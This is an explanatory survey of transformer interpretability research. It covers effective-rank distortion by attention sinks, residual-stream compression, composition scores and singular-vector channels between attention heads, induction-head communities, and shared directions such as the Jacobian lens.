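*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that shows how much one token can distort the measured dimension. For the uncentred matrix of a single text, the largest singular value satisfies σ₁² ≥ M + αR, where M is the squared length of the first token's vector, R is the summed squared lengths of all the others, and α is the fraction of R that lies along the first token's direction. Suppose a text has 100 vectors, and all but the first have length 1. If the first has length 10, M is 100 and R is 99, so one direction holds at least half of the total squared length. If the first has length 100, one direction holds at least 99%.

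A single very long vector can also sharply lower the effective rank. Ninety-nine perpendicular vectors of length 1 have an effective rank of 99. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1,000 lowers the effective rank to 2, although the other 99 vectors have not changed.

A well-known finding is that representations seem to "compress" in the middle layers. In Llama 3 8B, the normalised entropy of the variances fell to 0.02, but it stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 when Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first MLP's contribution to the first token. Their theorem shows that the drop would occur even if all the other tokens kept all their dimensions, so it is weak evidence that the model discards anything. They nevertheless interpret it as a phase in which the model keeps a few dominant directions and discards redundant information. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports that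 intrinsic dimension, which depends on distances between neighbours and not on the few longest vectors, peaked in the middle layers of all six models it covers.

The practical remedy is to report the dimension count with and without the first token and any other tokens that have massive activations. Plotting the vectors' lengths layer by layer also helps, since they can change abruptly. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to one layer, where the first token's vector suddenly grows and becomes almost identical across inputs.

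Depth also distorts variance, but more gradually. Suppose an embedding and the 24 component outputs of a 12-layer model are all perpendicular and equally long. By the last layer, the stream is five times as long as the embedding, and the embedding's share of the squared length has fallen from 100% to 4%. A 95% threshold would now discard the embedding entirely. Early information can thus lose variance share without being erased, because later layers add more. A spectrum that pools several layers has a related problem, since it mostly reflects the layers with the longest vectors.

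Directions with little variance can still matter, because a component multiplies the variation along each direction by its own weights. A direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a weight of 100 has four times the effect of one with a standard deviation of 5 and a weight of 0.5. In the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the weakest 127 of 4,096 directions lowered performance by about 1%, the maximum loss allowed, which suggests that low-variance directions matter in practice.

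### Cutting the stream after training

A more direct test removes dimensions and measures how much worse the model predicts. *SliceGPT* (2024) did this to trained models to make them smaller. *IrekoGPT* (2026), a successor, describes the central step. The method collects the activations Z at a layer, finds their principal components (the singular directions of the centred activations), and keeps the top r as the columns of a matrix Q. These minimise the squared error ‖Z − ZQQᵀ‖² among all sets of r perpendicular directions. The smaller model then works with the r numbers ZQ, and the procedure folds Q into the neighbouring weight matrices before moving on to the next layer.

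This depends on the freedom to rotate the stream, since the cut removes directions and not coordinates. SliceGPT's developers first planned to compare their method with one that removed the columns or rows of the weights with the smallest norms. After they had removed just a few columns, the model's perplexity rose into the thousands. (Perplexity is e to the power of the average loss per token, so lower is better.)

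But the minimised error is still a variance, so this cut keeps a strong direction that nothing reads and drops a weak one that a later head uses. A large loss after the cut shows that the removed directions mattered to this model, but a model trained with fewer dimensions might not need them.

### Confining the stream during training

Some groups have trained models with fewer dimensions from the start to reduce the data sent between computers. They want to train one model with its layers split across computers in different places, and sending the whole stream over an ordinary internet connection is too slow.

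*Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025), first titled *Protocol Models*, describes a transformer in which every layer except the last can write only to a shared subspace. In the main experiments, this subspace has 40 dimensions out of 4,096. Sums of vectors in a subspace stay in it, so everything these layers have added can be sent between computers as 40 numbers per token. The receiving computer looks up the token embeddings itself and adds them back. In a separate run with 640 million parameters, the constrained model reached a perplexity of 12.53 on web text, compared with 12.61 for an ordinary model.

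The full stream could still have a high effective rank, even though the layers write to only 40 dimensions, or 1% of the total, because most of the token embedding is a fixed vector outside the shared subspace. When Ramasinghe and colleagues tried to confine the embeddings to that subspace too, performance suffered. *Agora* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the embeddings and all layer outputs share one subspace by construction.

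Aboudib and colleagues went further by placing a bottleneck after each block of a two-billion-parameter model except the last, so that the whole stream at a position, including the embedding, had to pass through 40 or 32 numbers. The final perplexities were 21.60 and 21.77, against 21.75 without a bottleneck. However, the models also differed in their optimisers. The compressed models used Muon, which spreads each update more evenly over directions, while the baseline used AdamW, a variant of Adam. Aboudib and colleagues found that Muon learns faster, so it may have offset some of the performance lost to compression.

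Their result also concerns a different kind of dimension, because the networks on either side of the bottleneck are nonlinear. The 32 numbers can therefore describe a curved surface that extends into many more than 32 linear dimensions. At 16 bits each, they can also store 512 bits, far more than the 16 needed to identify a token in a vocabulary of 50,000.

A fixed shared subspace did much worse in an independent test. In *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026) trained models of 150 million to one billion parameters on equal amounts of text. Subspace Networks raised the loss by 8% to 15%, even though they kept 256 of the models' 1,024 to 2,048 dimensions. When Subspace Networks were trained with AdamW, the increase was 11% to 26%, but the uncompressed models used Muon. In the largest model, the loss rose from 2.68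 to 3.05, raising the perplexity from 14.6 to 21.1. Janson and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but Aboudib and colleagues, using their own implementation, also found that Subspace Networks did worse than their own alternative.

The rival method learns a separate subspace for each boundary between computers, along with the rest of the model. With the same 256 dimensions, the loss rose by at most about 2%. The learned subspaces differed by average angles of 53° to 72°. So forcing all layers to share one fixed subspace seems to raise the loss more than limiting the number of dimensions does. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) similarly argues that a fixed subspace may not contain the best solution.

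Janson and colleagues also measured the residual stream of an ordinary 150-million-parameter model after 3,000 training steps. After subtracting the token embeddings, they found that 250 of the 1,024 dimensions held 99% of the squared length. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 96.9% from Llama-3.1-8B, because the models differ, and this figure leaves out the embeddings and measures squared length, while the Llama figure measures loss.

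Training a model with a bottleneck can also create the low rank that the experiment is meant to detect. A random 128-dimensional subspace of a 1,024-dimensional stream should hold 12.5% of any given vector's squared length. When Janson and colleagues trained a model with such a subspace as its fixed bottleneck, the subspace held about 36% of what the layers had added to the embeddings. With a learned subspace of the same size, the share was about 80%. The layers had adapted to write into the subspace that the bottleneck let through. A low loss in such a model shows that a transformer can work with that few dimensions, but one trained without a bottleneck may use far more.

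## Finding the channel between two attention heads

Two heads can communicate along a single direction even when the activations around them fill hundreds of dimensions. Finding that direction starts with a measure of how far the later head reads what the earlier one writes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues proposed one in 2021 that needs only the weights, the composition score:

composition score = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

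W, the writer, is the OV matrix of the earlier head, and R, the reader, is a matrix of the later head. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The right choice of R depends on which input of the later head you are asking about:

- In query composition, the earlier head changes what the later head looks for, and R is W_KᵀW_Q.
- In key composition, it changes which positions match, and R is W_QᵀW_K.
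- In value composition, it changes what the later head copies, and R is the later head's OV matrix.

A score of 0 means that the reader picks up nothing the writer can write. A score of 1 requires both matrices to have rank one and the reader to read exactly the direction the writer writes to, so real heads score far lower. Two heads with 64 equal singular values each would score only 0.125 even if one read exactly the subspace that the other wrote to.

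### How a whole-head score hides a channel

Suppose a writer has two singular values, 3 and 1, and a reader responds only to the weaker of the two writing directions, with strength 1. The channel between them is perfect, but the score for the whole writer is just 0.32. Splitting the writer into its rank-one components and scoring each one separately reveals the channel:

| Writer | ‖RW‖ | ‖W‖ | Score |
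|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | 1 | √10 | 0.32 |
| First component (singular value 3) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Second component (singular value 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The square of the whole-head score is the average of the components' squared scores, weighted by their squared singular values. In this example, the average is (9 × 0 + 1 × 1)/10 = 0.1, so the whole-head score is its square root, 0.32. In a head with 64 components, a channel carried by one component has much less effect on the whole-head score. For example, the whole head scores 0.07 if all its singular values are equal, one component scores 0.5, and the other 63 score 0.036, which is about what a random direction scores in GPT-2 small.

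The split has two weaknesses. First, a component's singular value cancels out of its score, so a component can score highly even if it writes almost nothing. Second, when two singular values are nearly equal, the decomposition determines the plane their directions span but barely constrains the directions within it. A one-dimensional channel in that plane could then show up as two components scoring 0.71 each.

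### The indirect-object task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tried the split on a mechanism whose attention heads Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced in 2022. In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "After Mary and John sat down to lunch, John passed the salt to" with "Mary". Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Inhibition heads use this to write a signal at the last position, which reduces a mover head's attention to "John". The mover head copies the name it attends to, so the model predicts "Mary".

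Attention heads are usually labeled by layer and then by head, both counted from zero. Merullo and colleagues studied how the inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 affect the queries of mover head 9.9. They knew that these heads interact, but the interacting pairs didn't consistently have higher whole-head composition scores than random pairs.

After the split, one component of head 8.6 scored 5 standard deviations above the average for that head's 64 components, whereas the largest of 64 normally distributed scores would typically be about 2.3 above. The high-scoring component was component 2, counting from zero, so two others had larger singular values. Each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant component. Duplicate-token head 3.0 had two dominant components, which composed with the values of the inhibition heads.

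A high score shows only that the later head could read the component. To test whether it does, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value to zero, rebuilt the head's matrices and ran the model. They measured an inhibition score, which is the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name. Removing the top-scoring component of a single head generally reduced the inhibition score by 7% to 14%, but removing head 7.3's component alone had little effect.

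Those reductions look modest because other inhibition heads were still sending their signals. Stronger evidence came from keeping only one component in every inhibition head. Keeping the top-scoring component lowered the inhibition score from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping the component with the largest singular value lowered it to 0.04. The component a head can write most strongly is therefore not necessarily the one the next head uses.

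### Steering along a line

A rank-one component writes along a single line, so researchers can vary its output along that line and see what changes. Merullo and colleagues replaced an inhibition head's entire output with a chosen multiple of the component's writing direction, which also removed whatever the head had copied from the prompt. They used 200 prompts, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first.

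Moving one way along the line for a component of head 8.10 made the mover head avoid the first name, and moving the other way made it avoid the second, whichever name was correct. The direction therefore encodes a name's position in the order, not the name itself. Components from unrelated heads didn't have this effect.

They then tested the model's predictions by subspace patching, taking the contents of the channel from a minimally different prompt. Two measures describe the result. The fractional logit-difference decrease is the percentage by which the patch shrinks the gap between the scores of the two names. At 100% the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the other name. Interchange accuracy is the percentage of prompts on which the model actually switches its prediction to the other name. For comparison, Merullo and colleagues cite two results from earlier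 work by Makelov and colleagues:

| Patch | Logit-difference decrease | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of Makelov and colleagues | −8% | 0% |
| Inhibition channel found from the weights | 97.5% | 35% |
| Direction optimised for this task by gradient descent | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Intervening on the inhibition channel removes nearly all of the average preference but reverses the prediction on only about a third of prompts. The effect is close to that of a direction fitted to the task, which is impressive for a channel found from weights. This result doesn't show that the channel is the only route, and a subspace patch can also succeed by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

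### The Laundry List as a capacity test

The inhibition channel seems to point to a position among two names, so Merullo and colleagues built a task to test how many positions it can distinguish. Each prompt lists N objects to buy, then repeats all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. They used 250 prompts for each N from 3 to 20.

Moving along a single component's line could direct the mover head to the first or last object, but not reliably to those between. This is expected because the mover head's score for object j has the form aⱼ + αbⱼ, where α is the position on the line. The object with the largest b scores highest when α is large and positive, and the object with the smallest b scores highest when α is large and negative. Any other object needs a large enough aⱼ to score highest at some intermediate α.

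Merullo and colleagues therefore combined the top components of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 and tried all 9,261 points on a three-dimensional grid, from −100 to 100 in steps of 10 along each axis. The space divided into wedge-shaped regions, one for each object, and new wedges appeared as the list grew. At around 9 or 10 objects, the wedges became small and began to fragment.

They also placed the components in the region that belonged to the correct object. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The model could not have made these gains by itself, because the experimenters supplied the position of the right answer. The test measures how well the rest of the model can use a correct pointer.

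Three dimensions don't impose a limit of nine or ten objects. Even in a plane, any number of directions can each have a wedge where they win, although ten equal wedges would be only 36° wide. The limit lies in how precisely the model can write and read the pointer. (Nor do these regions amount to ten features in three dimensions. The pointer is one variable with up to ten values, and only one value applies at a time.)

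Larger models also get worse as the list grows, though more slowly. Pythia-6.9b did well up to around ten objects. Merullo and colleagues did not test whether it uses the same mechanism.

### Where the method came up short

Merullo and colleagues found no such channel for induction. When they scored the components of previous-token head 4.11 against the keys of induction head 5.5, none stood out. One plausible reason is that an induction head has to match the identity of a token, which could be any of about 50,000, whereas an inhibition head needs to send only a position. A signal spread evenly over many components would produce no outlier. The result is therefore evidence against a channel of one or two dimensions between these heads, but a larger channel could still exist.

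Knowing the circuit in advance also made the search much easier. Merullo and colleagues started from the top component of head 7.9 and judged by eye, from a plot, that other heads of the known circuit stood out by their scores alone. Finding a new connection was harder. Component 0 of head 8.3 had a higher composition score with mover head 9.9 than any component of any other head, but removing this component changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01.

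That head, whose component composed most strongly with head 9.9, may do something else, but this is one of the least certain findings. It gave a noun about 35% of its attention when the noun suited a later verb and 5% when it didn't, so it might signal plausible continuations. However, adding a large multiple of its component to the stream raised the mover head's attention to the relevant token only from 9% to 12%, and inconsistently.

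Most of the evidence came from GPT-2 small. Merullo and colleagues also found an inhibition head with one dominant component in Pythia-160m, a model of similar size. But Pythia, like most recent models, uses rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The rotation is applied between W_Q and W_K, so the QK matrix varies with the distance between tokens, and Merullo and colleagues could not compute query or key composition scores for Pythia.

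### From weights to particular prompts

Researchers have decomposed transformer weights this way since at least 2022, when Beren Millidge and Sid Black published the post *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable*. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) reports that the post showed interpretable singular vectors for OV matrices and MLP weights, but not for QK matrices.

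Franco and Crovella took the QK matrix as their starting point and included the activations. When a head attends from position i to position j, singular value decomposition splits the attention score into 64 terms:

score = Σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · xⱼ)

Here uₖ and vₖ are the singular directions on the query and key sides, and σₖ is the singular value. A term is large only if both stream vectors have substantial components along the matching directions. Unlike the composition score, which measures what a head could read, this sum shows what it did read in a particular case.

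Franco and Crovella treat the largest set of terms that sums to zero or less as noise, and count the remaining terms as signal. If the terms are 12, 7, 3, 2, −1, −2 and −3, the last five are noise because they add up to −1. The signal is 12 and 7, so it has two dimensions and a sum of 19, close to the full score of 18. In GPT-2 small, the signal typically had 20 or fewer dimensions, and often 2 or 3. The number was also low on ordinary text from the Pile.

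The rule itself lowers the count because positive and negative terms cancel. If 64 independent, normally distributed terms happened to sum to two standard deviations above zero, the rule would classify only about nine of them as signal. So a count of 2 or 3 is informative, but a count of 15 is not much evidence of a low-rank channel.

The differences between heads are more persuasive because they fit what the heads do. Inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six terms. Previous-token head 4.11 mainly used one, perhaps because it only has to detect that two positions are adjacent. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used a broad set, which makes sense for a head that compares whole tokens.

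These directions also help identify which earlier head wrote the signal. Nearly every earlier head writes at least a little into the 64 dimensions that a later head reads, so simply measuring each head's contribution gives a long, noisy list. When Franco and Crovella counted only what each head wrote along the signal directions, head 8.6 stood out among the contributors to two mover heads. Removing signals usually made the model worse at the task and amplifying them made it better, although the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after the edit was generally above 0.999.

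*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) developed this into a method for tracing the signals a model uses to process a single prompt, in one run of the model.

### Why a singular vector should match a feature

The definition of singular value decomposition doesn't guarantee that its directions mean anything. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied when these directions should correspond to features. They added an attention head to the toy model of superposition and trained it to attend whenever one particular feature was present in the query and another in the key. With 20 features in 10 dimensions, the trained head had one large singular value, and the corresponding singular vectors lined up with those two features.

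They also prove a version of this. If the head's target depends on a single pair of features, the trained QK matrix has rank one. If all the features together spread evenly in every direction, the matrix's singular vectors match the pair exactly. Otherwise, they match after a correction for the uneven spread.

Without the head, the toy model's 20 features formed ten pairs of opposite directions. With it, the two features that the head used became perpendicular to all the others, and the remaining 18 shared eight dimensions. The same model therefore contained both a clean one-dimensional channel on each side of the head and more features than dimensions. When a head had to recognise more pairs of features than it had dimensions, some of the features it used also began to overlap.

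Nobody knows a real model's features in advance, so Franco, Loughridge and Crovella tested an indirect prediction. If singular vectors match features, a few of them should account for most of a head's preference for one token over the others. In Pythia-160m, 1 to 4 singular vectors were typically enough for the heads of the indirect-object circuit. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while leaving the singular values unchanged removed this effect, so it comes from the directions rather than from a few large singular values.

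The largest contributions often came from among the smallest singular values. Similarly, *Small Singular Values Matter* finds that in pretrained transformers, both the smallest and the largest singular values differ from those of a random matrix. Keeping only a head's top few components before looking for a channel is therefore likely to discard the channel.

### Whether the ranks stay low

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) asked how many singular directions GPT-2 small needs for a whole task. They gave every direction in every head and MLP a weight between 0 and 1, and trained these weights to preserve the model's predictions while keeping as few directions as possible. For OV and MLP matrices, a direction with weight 0 carried activations from an altered prompt rather than being set to zero.

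For the indirect-object task, about 9% of directions were enough to match the full model's prediction on 77% of prompts, and accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. For a task that requires a number greater than an earlier one, Ahmad and colleagues removed 95%, but the predictions then matched on only 33% of prompts. (Several answers can be correct in that task, so an exact match is a strict test.)

Nine per cent can still be a large number of directions. The heads alone have 18,576 singular directions in this decomposition, so the same share of them would be about 1,600. A task can involve many channels even if each is narrow.

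One head can also have several channels, so low rank for one job does not mean the whole head has low rank. In mover head 9.6, Ahmad and colleagues found one direction that separated names from actions, another that responded strongly to names, and a third, with the largest singular value, that responded almost only to the first token.

The best evidence for larger models comes from *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), which traced circuits in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160m and Google's Gemma-2 2B. Its method, ACC++, pairs each earlier component with each singular direction of the later head's QK matrix, ranks the pairs by their effect on attention, and removes them in that order until the attention weight falls below a threshold. Across the tasks studied, most signals used a single singular direction.

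This way of counting can miss directions. Suppose a token's score is 6 higher than the scores of 100 other tokens, which gives it 80% of the attention, and three directions each contribute 2 to that lead. Removing one of them reduces the attention to 35%. If the method stops once attention falls below 50%, it would report one direction, although three contributed.

ACC++ also works around the problem with RoPE. It applies an equivalent rotation to the stream vectors before they reach the head, so that one fixed QK matrix gives the correct scores at every distance. This requires W_Q and W_K to have full rank, which they did in all three models. But the rotation depends on the token's position, so a singular direction no longer corresponds to one fixed direction in the stream, and the claim that two heads communicate through one direction is weaker for Gemma than for GPT-2.

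Signals were hardest to interpret in the largest model. Franco, Rohr and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from examples, then tested whether the description picked out further examples better than chance. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160m and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The models differ in more than size, so these results don't establish a scaling trend, but a low-rank signal in a larger model may well have no short description.

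The signals also changed with the prompt. In GPT-2 small, mover head 9.9 received very different signals depending on whether the correct name came first or second, though it did the same job in both cases. In mGPT, a multilingual model, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same heads but partly different signals. If each signal has one dimension but differs between prompts, the channel between two heads has more dimensions across all prompts than on any one prompt.

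## Finding directions that many components share

A channel between two heads may use a direction that no other component reads, or one that dozens of components read. Studying one pair at a time can't distinguish these cases, because a shared direction looks like a channel in every pair that uses it. Distinguishing them requires scoring each writer against every later reader, or starting from a direction and counting the components that use it.

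### Scoring every writer against every reader

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Zhe Wang scores every possible pair of writer and reader in seven models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B. The score, which Wang calls the coupling coefficient, C, extends the composition score from heads to single neurons, the token embeddings, GPT-2's position vectors and the unembedding (the matrix that turns the final stream into a score for each next token). GPT-2 small has 633 million pairs in which the writer comes early enough to reach the reader, and nearly all of them are pairs of neurons.

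The coefficient has an exact chance level, which comes from writing its square as a weighted average:

C² = Σₖₗ pₖ qₗ cos²θₖₗ

pₖ is the share of the reader's squared singular values that belongs to its k-th reading direction, qₗ is the same for the writer's l-th writing direction, and θₖₗ is the angle between the two directions. If the writer is rotated at random, each squared cosine averages 1/d, because the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1. The weights pₖqₗ also add up to 1, so the expected value of C² is 1/d whatever the singular values are. In GPT-2 small that is 0.0013, which corresponds to a score of about 0.036.

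Averaged over the later head's keys, queries and values, between 70% and 89% of each model's head pairs lay more than two standard deviations from chance. In a randomly initialised model, only 2% to 3% did on each side. GPT-2 small had many pairs on both sides:

| Input of the later head | Above chance | Below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 55% | 34% |
| Queries | 61% | 27% |
| Values | 25% | 65% |

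In a pair below chance, the later head reads less of what the earlier one writes than it would if their subspaces were randomly oriented. Richard Wang calls such pairs avoidant. They emerge later in training than the coupled pairs. After 1,000 steps of training Pythia-160m, 61% of pairs were above chance for keys and almost none were below. Avoidance appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000 and kept growing. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that heads could use subspaces that don't overlap, and training seems to make many heads here overlap less.

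These percentages show how many pairs differ from chance, but the differences can be small. For two heads with 64 equal singular values each, the standard deviation of C² is only 2% of its mean, so a score of 0.0368 instead of 0.0361 would be two standard deviations above chance. For heads 4.7 and 8.10 of GPT-2 small, a real pair, the trained score was 15.7 standard deviations above chance, while a score of zero would have been 36 below. Those two figures imply that C² was about 44% above its chance level and that the score was near 0.043.

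A pair of heads can also score above chance without having a private channel. Suppose every head put 10% of its squared reading strength and 10% of its squared writing strength on one common direction. That direction alone would add 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to C² for every pair, nearly eight times the chance level. Every pair in the model would look strongly coupled, even though they all shared a single channel.

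Sorting the scores by layer shows some sharing. Heads and neurons in every layer read the token embeddings more than chance predicts, and the effect is stronger for neurons in later layers. The share of neurons above chance exceeds the share below by 8 percentage points in layer 0 and by 88 in layer 11. Far fewer components read the position vectors. Heads in layers 1 and 2 do, but almost all other heads read them less than chance predicts.

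Pairs of neurons are mostly at the other extreme. Each neuron reads along one direction and writes along one, so the coefficient for a pair is the absolute value of the cosine between the earlier neuron's write direction and the later neuron's read direction. The great majority of the 623 million neuron pairs in GPT-2 small follow the chance distribution. But 140,927 pairs have a coefficient above 0.2, where chance predicts about 14, and 2,066 of them are above 0.5. The activations of those 2,066 pairs had a median correlation of 0.31 on ordinary text, against 0.03 for random pairs, which suggests that these connections are in use.

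### Groups of heads

Since nearly half of all head connections are above chance, Richard Wang used a stricter standard to find the exceptional ones. He compared each connection only with others of the same type that span the same number of layers. This discounts anything those connections share, including any direction they all use equally. GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible connections, counting three inputs for each pair of heads, and 1,051 of them met the standard.

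The connections that passed often link heads in distant layers. About 6% of head pairs in adjacent layers had at least one, compared with 11% to 14% of pairs seven or more layers apart. An algorithm for finding densely connected groups sorted 133 of the 144 heads into five groups, each spanning at least eight of the 12 layers. One group of 30 heads contained all five of the model's main induction heads and two of the three mover heads from the indirect-object task.

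Richard Wang then tested whether this community performs induction. Each prompt was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of it. Only copying helps predict random tokens, so the loss on the first block minus the loss on the second measures induction. In GPT-2 small, this difference was 12.4 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural, and each extra nat of loss divides the probability of the correct token by 2.7.) Replacing the output of each of the community's 30 heads with its average removed 94.7% of the difference. Doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%.

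The heads in the community are also redundant. Ablating the five induction heads alone removed only 60.8% of the gain. Ablating previous-token head 4.11 removed 1.9% and ablating the other 24 heads removed 13.5%, but ablating all 25 together removed 72.9%. Other heads in the community can evidently compensate when 4.11 is missing, so a search that ablates one head at a time would miss most of the community.

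This experiment removes heads, so it doesn't show which directions they use to communicate. It is also less informative in larger models, where the communities are very large. In Pythia-2.8B, the community had 443 of the 1,024 heads. Removing it destroyed 97.1% of induction, but removing a layer-matched control destroyed 90.5%, because half of the control's heads came from the community itself. There weren't enough other heads to fill it. Removing a control of the same size drawn only from outside the community destroyed 2.9%.

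### Why whole-head scores worked here

The map relies on whole-head scores, which Merullo and colleagues had found too noisy to identify the inhibition heads that communicate with a mover head. But head 4.11 has the highest score of all earlier heads for the keys of each of the five induction heads, including head 5.5, for which splitting 4.11 into components had revealed no outlier.

The two results are consistent if the channel between these heads is broad. Suppose all 64 components of a head score 0.1 with a later head. The whole head then also scores 0.1, almost three times the chance level, but no component is an outlier. A whole-head score is therefore better at detecting a signal spread over many directions, while splitting the head is better for a signal in one or two, like that of the inhibition heads. When the channel's width is unknown, it makes sense to compute both scores.

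Another option is to ignore the singular values. *Measuring affinity between attention-head weight subspaces via the projection kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) does this to rank the head pairs of GPT-2 small. According to *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, the measure covers only heads, and the analysis concentrates on the top twenty pairs. Without singular values, a direction that a head writes strongly counts the same as one it hardly uses. This can help because a channel can lie along a weak direction. In the earlier example, the writer has singular values 3 and 1, and its reader responds only to the weaker direction. The score is 0.32 with the singular values and would be 0.71 if both directions counted equally.

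### Pooling the weights to find two directions

To look for directions that the whole model shares, Richard Wang scores a single direction v against every matrix through which a head reads or writes, plus the embeddings and the unembedding. For each matrix, the squared score is the share of the matrix's squared size that lies along v. The sum of these shares is v's total, in which every matrix counts equally. The directions with the highest totals are the top eigenvectors of one d × d matrix, so a single decomposition finds them, much as it finds the principal components of activations.

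The totals decline smoothly, with no gap to separate shared directions from the rest. Wang keeps the top ten, then chooses the two with the highest ratio of position information to token information, because induction depends on position. For GPT-2, the method uses only weights, since the position information comes from the model's table of position vectors. Pythia has no such table, so Wang estimates the position information from activations, by averaging the mid-layer stream at each position over sequences of random tokens.

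The further rule selects the two most positional of ten widely shared directions, rather than the two most widely shared (those with the highest totals). In Pythia-160m, deleting the pair it selects destroyed 95.8% of induction, compared with 46% for the pair with the highest totals.

Deletion means setting the stream's coordinates along both directions to zero at the input of every layer and before the unembedding. Wang compared the result with deleting the top two principal components of mid-layer activations, and with deleting random planes. The table gives the share of the induction gain destroyed, followed by the rise in loss on ordinary text in nats:

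| Model | Two directions from pooled weights | Top two principal components | Random plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% (+1.6) | 87.4% (+7.0) | 0.2% (+0.1) |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% (+3.4) | 88.5% (+7.7) | 1.3% (+0.1) |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% (+1.3) | 86.6% (+3.4) | 0.1% (0.0) |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% (+8.1) | 42.0% (+3.8) | 3.0% (+0.2) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% (+9.7) | 78.0% (+7.2) | 0.2% (0.0) |
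| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% (+8.6) | 84.5% (+8.2) | 0.2% (0.0) |

A seventh model, GPT-Neo-125M, is missing because even random planes destroyed 60% to 98% of its induction.

### What the deletion damages

For Pythia-6.9B, the figure in brackets matters more than the percentage. A rise in loss of 8.6 nats divides the probability of the correct next token by about 5,400 (geometric average). Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so a model that started at 2 nats would reach 10.6, hardly better than guessing. A model in that state can't copy or do much else.

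Before the deletion, Pythia-6.9B had a loss of 12.76 on the random block and 0.34 on the copy. Afterwards the losses were 16.78 and 15.47. The gain on the copy fell from 12.42 to 1.31, the reported 89.5% reduction, but both losses are now far worse than uniform guessing would give, so the model is making confident wrong predictions on both blocks.

The result is cleaner in GPT-2 small, where the loss on the random block rose only from 12.56 to 12.84 while the loss on the copy rose from 0.25 to 11.89. Removing the principal components disrupted induction slightly less and damaged ordinary text far more, so the directions found from the pooled weights were more selective. Removing these directions still raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, which multiplies the perplexity by about five.

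This advantage disappears in all three Pythia models, where the pooled directions raised the text loss more than the principal components did. In Pythia-6.9B, the two planes are also partly aligned, since a direction in one is only about 34° from a direction in the other.

The GPT-2 result is unlikely to mean that induction is stored in two dimensions. The model has to carry a token's identity to copy it, but the selection rule favours directions with little token information. More plausibly, induction needs something that lies along these directions, such as a position signal, while the identity of the copied token lies elsewhere.

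Deleting the two directions could also exaggerate the effect, because it sets their coordinates to zero, which removes their averages too. When Richard Wang ablated heads, he kept their average output in place, because later components depend on it and setting a head to zero makes it look more important than it is. Replacing the two coordinates with their averages would show how much of the damage comes from losing a constant. Deleting random planes can't show this, since a random plane in GPT-2 small contains on average only 0.26% of any vector's squared length.

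In the three Pythia models, Wang also varied the number of directions deleted:

| Directions deleted | Pythia-160m | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 95.8% (+8.1) | 85.9% (+9.7) | 89.5% (+8.6) |
| Three | 95.6% (+9.5) | 97.7% (+10.2) | 85.2% (+11.4) |
| Four | 96.2% (+10.6) | 100.1% (+11.0) | 86.1% (+12.4) |

Wang concludes that two is the smallest effective number of directions, but the comparison starts at two, so removing just one might cause nearly all the damage. The text loss also keeps rising with each direction removed, as expected if each removal further breaks the model.

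### A shared set of directions for words

Directions that many components share need not form a small subspace. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a large set of shared directions, one for each token in the vocabulary, of which only a few are strongly active at a time. They worked at Anthropic, mainly on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. (The title refers to a theory in neuroscience, according to which information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.)

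They find the directions with a method that they call the Jacobian lens:

1. Take the stream at one layer and position, and compute how a small change in it would change the final stream at that position and at later ones. The result is a d × d matrix of rates of change, called a Jacobian.
2. Average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for the layer.
3. Multiply J by the unembedding. Each row of the product is a direction that belongs to one token.

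The dot product of an activation with a token's direction estimates how strongly the activation pushes the model toward producing that token, now or later. An older method, the logit lens, skips the first two steps and applies the unembedding directly to activations from the middle of the model. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens agree closely in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens also gives readable words in earlier layers where the logit lens doesn't.

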